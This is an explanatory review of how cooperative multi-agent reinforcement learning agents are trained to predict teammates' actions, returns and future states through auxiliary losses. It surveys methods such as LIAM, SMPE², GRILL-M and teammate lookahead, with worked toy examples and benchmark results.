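# Predicting teammates' intentions in cooperative reinforcement learning: returns, sub-goals and their alternatives

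## How an agent can be trained to predict its teammates

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent is any program that observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot or a player in a simulated football match. Agents in a team do better when they can predict one another's actions. For example, a robot that predicts its partner will take the left aisle can take the right one, so neither has to wait.

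Researchers call modelling any other agent opponent modelling, even when that agent is a teammate. The ego agent is the agent whose learning and decisions are being studied, and its teammates, or partners, are the agents or people who share its reward. An intention is whatever a method is designed to represent about a teammate's future behaviour. This definition is loose because methods differ in what the ego agent must predict, such as a teammate's next action, the reward the team can still expect, or a future situation the teammate seems to be heading for. Some agents instead infer a partner's goals or beliefs explicitly (theory of mind), or simulate the future inside a learned model of the environment (a world model).

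### The cooperative problem

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes all agents as acting simultaneously at each step, each from its own partial view. The environment then moves to a new state, every agent receives a new observation, and the team receives one joint reward.

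Write sₜ for the state of the environment at step t, oₜ and aₜ for the ego agent's observation and action, aʲₜ for the action of teammate j, and rₜ for the team's reward. The ego agent's history hₜ is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. Its policy π(a | hₜ) gives the probability of each action after that history. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from step t onwards:

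Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards worth more than late ones. When the reward is shared, Gₜ is the team return. The value function V(hₜ) is the ego agent's expected return after history hₜ if all agents keep their current policies. Many algorithms train two networks together, an actor that represents the policy and a critic that estimates the value. The networks are trained to reduce the reinforcement-learning loss, L_RL, which combines their errors.

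*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists what makes this harder than training a single agent. Each agent has only a partial view, so it lacks information it needs to make the best decision. The number of possible joint behaviours grows exponentially with team size. A shared reward also does not show whose action earned it. In an example from the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), three robots all try to pick something up. Two of them succeed together, the third fails because its skill level is too low, and all three receive the same reward of +1.

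The difficulty most relevant to prediction is that the teammates are learning too. For the ego agent, their policies are part of the environment. When those policies change, the same action in the same situation leads to a different result, so earlier experience goes out of date.

The textbook's Climbing game shows how predicting a partner's action can help an agent. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time and share the reward. They receive 11 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and 5 if both choose C. If one chooses A and the other B, they receive −30. The other mismatches give 0, except that they receive 6 when the ego agent chooses C and its partner chooses B. Against a partner that still chooses at random, the average reward is −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C, so an inexperienced learner drifts towards C. If it can predict that its partner will choose A, it can expect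 a reward of 11 from choosing A too.

But accurate prediction does not guarantee the best outcome. If two agents each correctly expect the other to play B, both are right to keep playing B, because either would earn less by switching alone. So they go on earning 7 when they could earn 11. Albrecht and colleagues similarly argue that whether agent models in general lead a team to the better solution depends on how the agents explore and how fast they learn.

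### Centralised training, decentralised execution

A single controller that sees everything and picks every agent's actions does not need to predict teammates, but it has more combinations of actions to try. In a foraging task with two agents and six actions each, a central learner faces 36 joint actions in every state, and Albrecht and colleagues found that two independent learners solved the task sooner. Central control also requires constant communication, which is unrealistic for, say, cars on a road. Fully independent learning avoids both problems, but the agents cannot use information about one another, even during training.

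Most methods for predicting teammates use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use information from all agents. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to the planning literature, calls it "quite vague", and interprets it broadly, allowing training to use any information that will be unavailable at execution, including the other agents' policies, their network parameters or a joint value estimate. A common example is a critic that takes every agent's observations as input, which is possible because the critic is not needed after training. Prediction tasks likewise use the other agents' data during training, as targets for the ego agent's predictions.

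### How an auxiliary loss works

Reward alone gives an agent only weak guidance on keeping track of its teammates. In many tasks it is zero for most of the episode, and it does not directly measure how well the agent's internal summary describes the situation. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add that facts about teammates may not affect an agent's own reward directly, so a network trained on reward alone may drop them even though they matter for coordination. An auxiliary loss supplies the missing feedback. The agent must predict some quantity, called the auxiliary target, in addition to earning reward, and the loss is its prediction error.

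The process starts with an encoder. This is usually a recurrent network, which reads the ego agent's observations and past actions one step at a time and carries a memory forward. At each step it outputs an embedding, a vector that summarises what the network has inferred so far:

zₜ = f(hₜ)

*SLICR* (2026) uses an embedding of 32 numbers. Training splits each history into five-step segments and propagates errors back only within each segment, but the encoder's memory carries over from one segment to the next. *TransAM* (2025) uses a transformer instead of a recurrent encoder, which lets it process a window of recent observations, actions and rewards together.

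The embedding then goes to two places. The policy receives it alongside the current observation, so that the ego agent can act differently with different partners. A second network, the decoder, receives the embedding and outputs a prediction of the target. The training program compares the prediction with what really happened and computes an error. In the general form that Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give for the single-agent case, the total loss is

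L = L_RL + Σₖ λₖLₖ

where Lₖ is the error on target k and λₖ is a weight that the researcher chooses. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring the prediction errors down. Since the decoder has nothing to work from except zₜ, it can improve only so far unless the encoder puts the relevant information about the teammate into the embedding.

*SLICR* trains one encoder with three prediction errors, for the other agents' observations, their current actions and their actions at five future horizons. Huang and colleagues use two prediction errors, one for each agent's motion and one for its future reward, and weight them separately.

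While the agents play in the simulator, the program records everyone's observations and actions, along with the rewards. This record provides the labels, which are the correct answers for training. The program can look up a teammate's action at step t, or the state n steps later, directly in the record. After the episode ends, it computes the return at step t by adding up the discounted rewards that followed. In Huang and colleagues' system, a central controller observes all the agents during training and produces these labels. Labels for teammates' actions or complete observations generally require access to the other agents, but when the reward is strictly shared, the return can be computed from the ego agent's own record of rewards.

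The decoder is needed only during training, when its prediction error shapes the encoder. The policy uses the embedding rather than the decoded prediction, so the decoder can be dropped after training, along with the need for labels. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) designed their method around this in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their encoder takes only the ego agent's own observations and actions as input, and the teammates' data serve only as labels for the decoder. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) uses the same design to produce what it calls a team embedding, and *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes a dedicated module with an auxiliary objective as the main recent approach to modelling other agents.

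Papoudakis and colleagues point out that this works only if the teammate's behaviour leaves some trace in what the ego agent observes. Without one, the encoder can learn only an average over the teammates it might be playing with. Even when there are traces, the embedding starts each episode close to that average and becomes more specific as evidence comes in. More broadly, Echchahed and Castro note that no theory guarantees that an auxiliary prediction helps the main task. The weights λₖ also need tuning, and an encoder with limited capacity can use it on details that are predictable but useless.

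### Blocking the policy's gradient

A loss's gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight in a network to reduce that loss. Unless it is blocked, the gradient of L_RL flows back through the policy into the encoder, where it is added to the gradient of the auxiliary losses. Huang and colleagues allow this. Their policy, critic and decoder all take the same hidden state as input, and the errors of all three shape it. The embedding is then a compromise between earning reward and predicting, and λ sets the balance. The prediction task has no effect if λ is too small, while too large a λ makes the encoder favor prediction even when this reduces the reward.

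Papoudakis and colleagues block the policy's gradient at the encoder. The policy still takes zₜ as an input, but the encoder learns only from prediction errors, so reward and prediction no longer compete to shape zₜ. With a single target, λ then affects little more than how fast the encoder learns. Papoudakis and colleagues gave the encoder and decoder a larger learning rate than the policy because the encoder and decoder trained stably. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also block the gradient, and they give each target its own encoder and decoder, so the auxiliary losses don't need to be weighted against one another either.

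The drawback of blocking is that the embedding's usefulness depends on the choice of target. If the target omits something the policy needs, training on reward cannot add it to the embedding, so the policy has to recover it from the current observation or do without. In single-agent work, according to Echchahed and Castro, even predicting random features can improve an agent's representation when the main task's gradient is cut off. But a teammate's plan is fairly specific information, and an arbitrary target seems unlikely to capture it.

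### Three targets

The most common target is the teammate's next action. It is "next" in the sense that all agents move at once, so the ego agent has to choose before it sees what the teammate does. The decoder outputs a probability q for each action the teammate could take, and the loss is the cross-entropy:

L_action = −log q(aʲₜ | zₜ)

The loss is about 0.1 if the decoder gave a probability of 0.9 to the action the teammate then took, and 2.3 if it gave a probability of 0.1. With several teammates, the program adds up the losses for each one.

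For the discounted team return, the decoder outputs a single number g(zₜ), and the loss is the squared error:

L_return = (g(zₜ) − Gₜ)²

In a game with a strictly shared reward, this target is close to what the critic already estimates. Predicting it as an auxiliary task can still make a difference when gradients from the policy and critic do not reach the encoder, because the embedding would otherwise, by design, contain no information about reward. Huang and colleagues use a richer target, predicting future reward separately for every agent. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues sum the ego agent's rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting. They also replace the squared error with a contrastive loss, which trains each embedding to match its own future return better than the returns of other samples.

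For the state n steps ahead, the decoder outputs a whole predicted state u(zₜ), and the loss is again a squared error, now over all the components of the state:

L_state = ‖u(zₜ) − sₜ₊ₙ‖²

The researcher fixes n in advance. If the true state is not recorded, the researcher can use the joined observations of all the agents instead, as Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues do.

### A corridor with three stations

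A toy example illustrates the differences. A partner stands at cell 0 of a corridor and can move one cell left or right per step. Stations at cells −2, −3 and +3 are worth 4, 10 and 10 points. The agents earn a station's points when both stand on it, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. Assume that the ego agent reaches the partner's chosen station in time and is not standing on −2 when a partner heading for −3 passes through. A partner heading for −2 arrives after two steps, so the return is 0.9² × 4 = 3.24. Reaching either of the other stations takes three steps, so the return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

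| Partner's plan | First action | Team return | Partner's cell after 1 step | Partner's cell after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station −2 | left | 3.24 | −1 | −2 |
| Station −3 | left | 7.29 | −1 | −3 |
| Station +3 | right | 7.29 | +1 | +3 |

(If the episode ends early, the last cell counts as the later one too.)

Even if an ego agent predicts its partner's next action perfectly, it can infer only which direction to go, not how far. Suppose it stops at −2 while the partner is heading for −3. When the partner steps onto −2, both agents are on a station, so the episode ends with 4 points instead of the 10 available. The partner acts the same way for both destinations until it reaches −2 and either stops or walks on, and by then the ego agent has already had to choose a station.

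Predicting the return has the opposite weakness. A perfect prediction of 7.29 rules out the poor station but doesn't distinguish between the two good ones, which are six cells apart. The embedding can therefore predict the return perfectly without containing any information on whether the partner will go left or right.

The partner's cell n steps ahead distinguishes all three plans when n = 3, but not when n is 1 or 2. One step ahead, the cell is −1 for both leftward plans and gives no information beyond the next action. Two steps ahead, it is −2 for both. Even with n = 3, the target does not reflect the rewards at the stations. A prediction of −2.5 is only half a cell off for either leftward plan, so the squared error is small, but the returns of those two plans differ by more than a factor of two.

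The prediction targets also differ in how well they handle uncertainty. If the three plans are equally likely and the ego agent has no evidence yet, the best next-action prediction gives "left" a probability of two thirds, which accurately summarizes the plans. The best squared-error prediction of the return is the average, 5.94. The best squared-error prediction of the state is cell −0.67, which is next to the partner's current position and is not the destination in any of the plans. A decoder that outputs a probability for each cell would avoid this.

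In this corridor, the next action and the return together also distinguish all three plans, although neither does so alone. This is one argument for training on several targets at once. The best target must depend on the task. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues contrast rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent's next move is all there is to know, with chess, where strong play depends on positions many moves away.

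### The environments used for testing

Most experiments take place in a handful of simulated games. Albrecht and colleagues describe the standard versions, and researchers often modify them.

- In predator-prey, a team of predators chases a faster prey across a plane with obstacles. In a harder variant that Papoudakis and colleagues used, a predator that catches the prey alone costs its team a point, and only a joint capture earns one. Their learning agent was the prey, so results under this name do not always concern cooperation.
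- Level-Based Foraging is a grid on which agents and food items have numerical levels. Agents next to an item can collect it if they try at the same time and their levels add up to at least the item's level, and some versions make every item too heavy for one agent.
- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) gives each agent one unit in a battle against the built-in AI of the video game StarCraft II, with a limited field of view and a shared reward for damage and victory. Starting positions are always the same in a given task, so a team can do well by memorising a sequence of moves. A later version, SMACv2, randomises positions and unit types.
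- Google Research Football is a physics-based football simulation, with scenarios that range from a few attackers against a goalkeeper to full matches of eleven a side. Agents earn reward for goals and, optionally, for moving the ball forward.
- In Overcooked, cooks in a cramped grid kitchen share the work of preparing and serving dishes. The version that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019 has only five kitchen layouts, but it comes with recordings of human players.

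## Predicting teammates' next actions and observations

By 2018, researchers had built models of other agents into deep reinforcement learning. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) asked whether agents that learn only from reward represent their teammates' plans anyway. If they do, an auxiliary loss might be unnecessary. The group's 2022 journal version added cross-validation and significance tests.

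### Intentions in agents trained only on reward

In the task, three agents on a flat surface must cover three landmarks. Their reward falls as the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent grows, and with every collision, so they do best when each agent covers a different landmark. Each agent observes its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. Its policy network has two hidden layers and no memory. Matiisen and colleagues trained the agents with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm in which each critic receives every agent's observations and actions. They defined a teammate's intention as the landmark it covers at the end of the episode.

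After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the networks, recorded 4,000 more episodes and trained linear probes on the recordings. A linear probe is a classifier that only computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it succeeds only if the information is already in an easily readable form. Each probe predicted which landmark another agent would end up covering. Some probes received the activations of a hidden layer, while others received the raw observation or the agent's chosen action. They trained a separate probe for each of the 25 steps in an episode.

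Guessing gives an accuracy of about 33%. Probes on the first hidden layer reached 50–70% in the 2018 experiments and 55–80% in the journal version, and they became more accurate as the episode went on. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate, perhaps because that layer is more involved in choosing the action. Probes on raw observations and on actions stayed close to chance.

This is a fairly modest kind of intention reading. The network computes the hidden layer from the observation, so the hidden layer contains no new information, but it makes the destination easier to read. Finding the landmark nearest to a given agent requires computing distances, which a hidden layer can do but a linear probe can't. The first-layer probes also beat chance at the first step, and Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the network may simply represent each agent as heading for its closest landmark.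 They did not alter the activations to see whether behaviour changed, so the probes don't show whether the policy uses this information.

A second experiment tested the agents' behaviour directly by replacing two of the three agents with scripted partners that each went straight to a fixed landmark, leaving one landmark free. In one training run, the original team covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes, and agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of those episodes. With scripted partners, agent 3 completed the task in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was free. The agents had divided up the landmarks during training, and agent 3 kept going to landmark 3 even when a scripted partner was heading there.

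Such habits would also let a probe score well by always naming the same landmark. For the main probe results, Matiisen and colleagues therefore used agents trained in a different way, with the order of the agents shuffled in every episode. Shuffling changes where each teammate's data appear in the observation, so an agent can't assume that the teammate in the first slot will take landmark 1. They also tried giving all agents one shared network, and training an ensemble of several networks for each position in the team. The journal version reports these average success rates over five training runs:

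| Training method | With the agents' own training partners | With two fixed-landmark partners |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MADDPG | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| One shared network | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Ensemble for each position | 60.8% | 29.5% |

Shuffling improved results with the scripted partners (p = 0.044), although success with familiar partners seemed to fall (p = 0.087). The ensemble did not help with scripted partners, because its members still developed favourite landmarks. The improvement from sharing a network was not statistically significant. So agents trained only on reward can represent something about their teammates' plans, but they have little need to respond to what a partner is doing if fixed roles earn the reward during training.

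### Action prediction as an explicit loss

Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict a teammate's actions. They started from A3C, an actor-critic algorithm in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel, and added a cross-entropy loss on the teammate's action. They compared two architectures. In the first, a single network outputs the ego agent's action probabilities, its value estimate and its prediction of the teammate's action, so all three errors train the shared layers. In the second, the network splits into two branches. One predicts the teammate's action, and its features are multiplied element by element with those of the branch that produces the policy and value. This design follows earlier work by Hong and colleagues, who trained agents to predict another agent's policy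 as an auxiliary task.

The cooperative test was a grid transport task in which two agents stand on either side of an object and carry it to a goal. The object moves only when both choose the same direction. The ego agent learned with one of two scripted teammates. The "hesitant" one moved randomly, with a bias towards the object and then the goal. The "stubborn" one preferred a particular route once it was holding the object.

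For the first 30,000 episodes, the prediction loss made little difference. After that, both versions with the loss earned more reward than plain A3C, on average over ten runs. The advantage of the three-output network became statistically significant from episode 60,000 with the hesitant teammate and from episode 90,000 with the stubborn one. Plain A3C's reward fell late in training with the hesitant teammate.

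The weight on the prediction loss hardly mattered with the hesitant teammate. With the stubborn one, a low constant weight of 0.1 and a weight that started at 1 and shrank quickly worked best. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues hypothesize that the stubborn teammate is easy to predict, so training can soon focus on the agent's own policy. Their setup was also easy because the ego agent could see the whole grid and its teammate never learned.

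A prediction loss can also change the teammate's behaviour. In TeamReg, which Roy, Barde and colleagues proposed in 2020, each agent learns to predict its teammates' actions, and an extra loss term pushes each agent's policy towards actions that its teammates can predict. This could help a team settle on shared habits. But an agent can be predictable without being useful, for example by never moving, so the extra term needs a suitable weight.

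### LIAM: reconstructing what a teammate sees and does

Papoudakis and colleagues dropped the assumption that the ego agent can see everything. Their method, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), uses the ego agent's own history to reconstruct both the observation and the action of the teammate at the current step. For an episode of H steps, the loss is

L_LIAM = (1/H) Σₜ [ ‖v(zₜ) − oʲₜ‖² − log q(aʲₜ | zₜ) ]

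Here oʲₜ is the teammate's observation and v(zₜ) is the decoder's reconstruction of it. The second term is the cross-entropy loss on the teammate's action.

The double speaker-listener test environment shows why predicting a teammate's observation can be useful. Two agents stand among a red, a green and a blue landmark. Each agent has a colour and must reach the landmark of that colour, but it can see only the other agent's colour. At every step, each agent sends a message of five numbers. The teammate's observation includes the ego agent's colour, so the ego agent works out its own destination by reconstructing that observation. LIAM predicts only current-step targets, which critics of action prediction consider short-sighted, but in this environment the teammate's current observation contains information that the ego agent needs for the whole episode.

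Papoudakis and colleagues prepared ten fixed policies for the other agents in each of three environments. They mainly compared LIAM with a recurrent agent that had no modelling loss and with an agent that received the other agents' true observations and actions even during execution. The second agent's returns give a rough upper limit. Over five runs, LIAM's returns were closer to this limit than to the recurrent agent's returns in all three environments. The recurrent agent also had a memory, so memory alone doesn't explain the gain. However, only one of the environments, double speaker-listener, was fully cooperative. In the foraging task, each agent's reward depended on its own contribution, and in predator-prey the ego agent was the prey.

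In double speaker-listener, the decoder identified both the teammate's action and the ego agent's colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps. In one episode, the ego agent was red. At the start, the decoder gave all three colours about equal probability. By step 7 it favoured blue, and the agent moved towards the blue landmark. The agent kept sending different messages, and after about ten steps the teammate's reactions had shifted the estimate to red, so the agent turned round.

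When the researchers removed either half of the loss in this environment, returns fell significantly. Returns were lowest when the decoder predicted the ego agent's own next observation and action and ignored the teammate's data. In another comparison, the ego agent learned to classify which of the ten policies it was facing. This method performed almost as well as LIAM in double speaker-listener, where the policies use clearly different messages for each colour. It did worse in the other two environments, where the classifier could not tell the policies apart.

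### SMPE²: filtering out uninformative features

LIAM's decoder has to reconstruct everything the teammates observe, including details that the ego agent doesn't need or can't infer. Its encoder learns only from prediction errors, so it isn't trained to favour information that would raise the return. Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025) make both criticisms in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration*. Their method, SMPE² (State Modelling for Policy Enhancement through Exploration), trains all the agents at once. Each agent has an encoder and a decoder, as in LIAM, but the decoder reconstructs only the teammates' observations and passes them through learned filters.

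A filter gives every feature of a teammate's observation, such as the position of one food item, a weight between 0 and 1. Let o⁻ be the teammates' observations joined together, ô⁻ the decoder's reconstruction of them and w the filter weights. The reconstruction loss is

L_rec = ‖w̃ · o⁻ − w · ô⁻‖²

The dot denotes feature-by-feature multiplication. The weights w̃ are an older copy of w that changes only once every 100,000 steps, which keeps the target steady. Suppose a feature has the value 1 and the decoder outputs 0.4. The squared error is 0.36 if both copies of the weight are 1, but only 0.0036 if both are 0.1, so the encoder can ignore the feature with little increase in the error.

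With this loss alone, the filters could bring the error to zero by setting every weight to zero. SMPE² prevents this with a second term, L_norm = −‖w‖², which gets smaller as the weights grow. A third term ties the filters to reward. It is the error of an additional critic, which estimates the team's value from the ego agent's own observation and the filtered observations of its teammates. If a filter removes something that the value depends on, this critic becomes less accurate, and training pushes the weight back up. Finally, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over embeddings instead of a single one, and the term L_KL keeps that distribution close to a standard normal distribution. The full loss for the beliefs is

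L_belief = L_critic + λ_rec L_rec + λ_norm L_norm + λ_KL L_KL

In the published algorithm, the encoder still learns only from L_rec and L_KL. Reward influences it indirectly, by changing which features the decoder has to reconstruct. SMPE² is therefore closer to LIAM than the criticism might suggest. Kontogiannis and colleagues also prove that adding the embedding doesn't lower the best return the team could achieve, because a policy can always ignore the embedding. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find a better policy.

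SMPE² also uses the embedding to encourage exploration. A hash function groups similar embeddings, and the agent receives a bonus of β/√n, where β is a weight and n is the number of times the agent has reached the current group. The bonus for the hundredth visit is therefore a tenth of the bonus for the first. Kontogiannis and colleagues call this exploration "adversarial" because an agent that seeks out unfamiliar observations also gives its teammates' decoders harder targets to predict. Unlike LIAM's encoder, SMPE²'s takes only the current observation as input, so that the bonus reflects how new the present situation is. The policy still receives the full history.

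The researchers tested SMPE² on three sets of tasks, with six runs for each:

- In the particle tasks, they left out the exploration bonus. The main one was Spread, the landmark task that Matiisen and colleagues had probed, now with 3, 4, 5 or 8 agents. SMPE² earned more than the four other algorithms, and it kept its advantage as the team grew.
- In six cooperative versions of Level-Based Foraging, the full method either reached higher returns or learned faster. On an 11 × 11 grid with three agents and two food items, the other methods never got beyond zero reward.
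- In three tasks from the Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots with a 3 × 3 view fetch requested shelves and earn a reward only on delivery. SMPE² had the highest returns in all three.

In ablations, SMPE² failed completely on hard tasks with sparse rewards when it had no exploration bonus. It also did worse without the filters, without the second critic's influence on the filters, or with a bonus based on raw observations instead of embeddings. Some runs collapsed when the filtered critic was also used to train the policy. The method was less sensitive to the weights. Any λ_norm between 0.1 and 1 gave about the same result, and raising λ_rec too far lowered performance only slightly.

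In one foraging state, two agents were in the same column, and the first agent's filter gave the second agent's horizontal position a weight of 0.05. Knowing that position would have added almost nothing to what the first agent could already infer.

Another test measured how often a simple classifier could identify which of three agents had produced an embedding, given its two-dimensional projection. The classifier was right 57.5% of the time with the full method, 80.8% without the filters and 99.3% without L_KL. Kontogiannis and colleagues conclude that the full method gives agents more cohesive beliefs about the state. The results show that the agents' embeddings overlap, but embeddings could overlap without being accurate.

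The foraging results are weak evidence for the teammate model specifically, because SMPE² would have failed on the hardest tasks without its bonus. The bonus also complicates the comparison with a multi-agent version of LIAM that the researchers wrote themselves. SMPE² beat that version, but it had no such bonus. The researchers also attribute LIAM's weakness to the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the team. That seems doubtful, since LIAM's decoder output grows only linearly when it predicts each teammate's action separately. The Spread results are more informative about the beliefs because they come from a version without the bonus. The extra networks are fairly quick to train. On one foraging task, SMPE² took 73 minutes to train, compared with 37 for the underlying actor-critic algorithm and 17 to 30 hours for three other exploration methods.

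### GRILL and GRILL-M: the same agent with and without the loss

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) compares two agents, GRILL and GRILL-M, that differ mainly in a teammate loss borrowed from LIAM. This isolates the effect of the loss better than most comparisons between methods, which change several things at once. The setting doesn't assume a shared reward. The ego agent's teammate may not share its goals, so the ego agent has to decide whether cooperating is worthwhile.

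The experiments use adapted versions of two grid games. In cooperative reaching, two agents earn a reward by meeting at one of four corners, each of which is worth either 1 or 0 to each agent. A central tile is worth 0.2 and needs only one agent. In the adapted Level-Based Foraging, the items are apples, oranges and plums, each agent wants only some of them, and some items need two agents. The ego agent sees the whole grid and a cue to its teammate's goals. The cue is a vector of the true goals with random noise added. In the main experiments, the noise has a variance of 0.05, so the cue is quite clear.

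GRILL (Goal selection by RL with Imitation for Low-Level control) learns in two stages. First, it learns how to pursue a goal from recordings of scripted agents. An encoder gives each recorded stretch of behaviour a discrete goal label, and a decoder learns to reproduce the actions from that label and the current observation. GRILL then keeps only this decoder, which serves as the low-level policy. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains a high-level policy to choose the goal. The idea is that every agent picks an apple in the same way, but whether an agent should go for the apple depends on its teammate.

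GRILL-M adds a recurrent encoder and a decoder in the second stage. The decoder predicts the teammate's current action, and the high-level policy receives the encoder's embedding along with the observation. The loss is the action-prediction term from LIAM's loss. Taylor-Davies and colleagues left out LIAM's observation-prediction term because the ego agent can already see everything.

GRILL and GRILL-M both achieved higher returns than the three baselines, which included LIAM, but the teammate loss contributed little to the improvement. The two performed equally well in cooperative reaching. In foraging, GRILL-M had a small advantage when the two agents' goals overlapped partly or not at all. It had no clear advantage when the teammate shared all of the ego agent's goals, which is the case closest to ordinary cooperation.

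The researchers suspected that the cue made the prediction redundant, so they added more noise to the cue. They trained 20 agents of each kind in the foraging game at each noise level and averaged the returns over the three degrees of overlap.

| Cue to the teammate's goals | GRILL-M's return compared with GRILL's |
|---|---|
| Clear (variance 0.05) | +5.5% |
| Very noisy (variance 1.0) | +95.2% |
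| None | +142.6% |

The advantage grew steadily as the noise increased. This makes sense because an ego agent that can't see what its teammate wants has to infer it from the teammate's actions, and learning to predict those actions should help. The percentages probably overstate the absolute gain, since GRILL's own return is likely to fall as the cue gets worse.

Some of the 142.6% may come from memory rather than from the prediction loss. GRILL-M's encoder has a memory, while GRILL's high-level policy sees only the current observation and so, without a cue, can't accumulate evidence from its teammate's earlier moves. Testing a version of GRILL with a recurrent policy and no teammate loss would separate the two effects. Papoudakis and colleagues included a recurrent agent with no teammate loss in their experiments, and LIAM still outperformed it, so it would be surprising if memory explained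 all of the 142.6%.

Better knowledge of the teammate may not fix every error in cooperation. In foraging, GRILL chose a worthwhile goal more than 90% of the time, but it passed up achievable joint goals slightly more often than the baselines did, even though the cue was clear.

### When the teammates are learning too

In Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' experiments, as in Papoudakis and colleagues', the other agents followed fixed policies, and both groups left teammates that learn to future work. When a team trains together, the policies to be predicted change with every update. Even if the ego agent models its current teammates perfectly, they change in the same round of updates in which it adapts to them, so it then has to work with teammates that behave differently.

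*Efficient Multi-Agent Cooperation Learning through Teammate Lookahead* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch "teammate delay". In its example, a purchaser learns to buy hamburger ingredients because the cook has been making hamburgers, while the cook switches to salad in the same update. Each has improved relative to the other's old policy, but together they can't produce a meal.

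Their analysis compares the team's actual return after an update with the objective that the agents were optimising. The possible gap depends on

αᵢ = maxₛ D_TV(πᵢ,new(· | s), μᵢ(· | s))

where πᵢ,new is agent i's policy after the update and μᵢ is the policy it followed while the team gathered data. D_TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, if an agent moves left with probability 0.9 before the update and 0.6 afterwards, and otherwise moves right, the distance is 0.3. The upper bound on the gap grows with the αᵢ and vanishes when they are all zero, which would require gathering data with the policies that the team is about to adopt. These aren't available in advance, because the update depends on the data.

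Chen and colleagues approximate the future policies by rehearsing the update. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Train a model of the environment on stored experience, so that it predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and everyone's actions.
2. Let the current policies play inside this model and carry out a trial update on the simulated experience. The resulting policies are a forecast of what the agents will become.
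3. Gather experience in the real environment with the forecast policies.
4. Go back to the current policies and update them on this experience, with a correction for the fact that other policies gathered it.

The forecast therefore covers how teammates will change between updates, rather than their next action within an episode. Throughout training in the simulated-robot tasks the researchers examined, the forecast was closer than the old policies to the policies the agents actually reached.

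A toy problem shows the effect. Two agents each choose a number between 0 and 1 and share the reward a₀³ − 2(a₀ − a₁)² + 3a₀. The best choice is 1 for both, but the middle term penalises them for differing, so the second agent should match the first. Both start at 0.1. Under MAPPO, a standard multi-agent policy-gradient algorithm, the second agent adapts to the first agent's earlier choices and so trails behind it. With lookahead, it stays closer, and they reach the optimum with far fewer samples.

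For the larger tests, Chen and colleagues added lookahead to HAPPO, an algorithm that updates agents one after another so that later agents can adjust to changes in earlier ones. As a conventional teammate-modelling baseline, they also built TAPPO, which adds a learned representation of teammates to MAPPO. The first six tasks below divide a simulated robot's joints among several agents (2×4 means two agents with four joints each), and their results are average scores. The football and StarCraft results are success rates and win rates.

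| Task | MAPPO | TAPPO | HAPPO | HAPPO with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2×4 | 1,034 | 2,055 | 2,471 | 3,393 |
| Ant 4×2 | 1,002 | 2,504 | 2,120 | 2,858 |
| HalfCheetah 2×3 | 2,160 | 2,155 | 2,910 | 3,316 |
| HalfCheetah 3×2 | 2,350 | 3,488 | 3,016 | 3,687 |
| Walker2d 2×3 | 1,853 | 1,476 | 2,545 | 2,048 |
| Walker2d 3×2 | 1,813 | 1,446 | 2,781 | 2,671 |
| Football, three against one | 66% | 77% | 86% | 82% |
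| Football, counterattack | 37% | 49% | 46% | 50% |
| Football, corner | 48% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| StarCraft, 3s5z | 91.9% | 90.3% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| StarCraft, 5m_vs_6m | 88.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 89.1% | 88.2% | 87.1% | 90.6% |

The comparison between MAPPO and TAPPO supports the objection about moving targets. When teammates were also learning, the teammate representation raised the average in six tasks and lowered it in the other six, although some of these differences are tiny. Modelling teammates evidently doesn't help reliably in this situation. However, TAPPO is only one design, and SMPE² did well in teams whose members all learned together.

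Lookahead improved on HAPPO in nine of the twelve tasks, but many of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Of the seven gains in the robot and StarCraft tasks, only those on Ant 2×4 and HalfCheetah 3×2 exceed twice the combined standard error. Lookahead scored lower on both Walker2d tasks, which Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute to the difficulty of modelling a robot that has to keep its balance. The results suggest that forecasting updates can help if the environment model is accurate enough.

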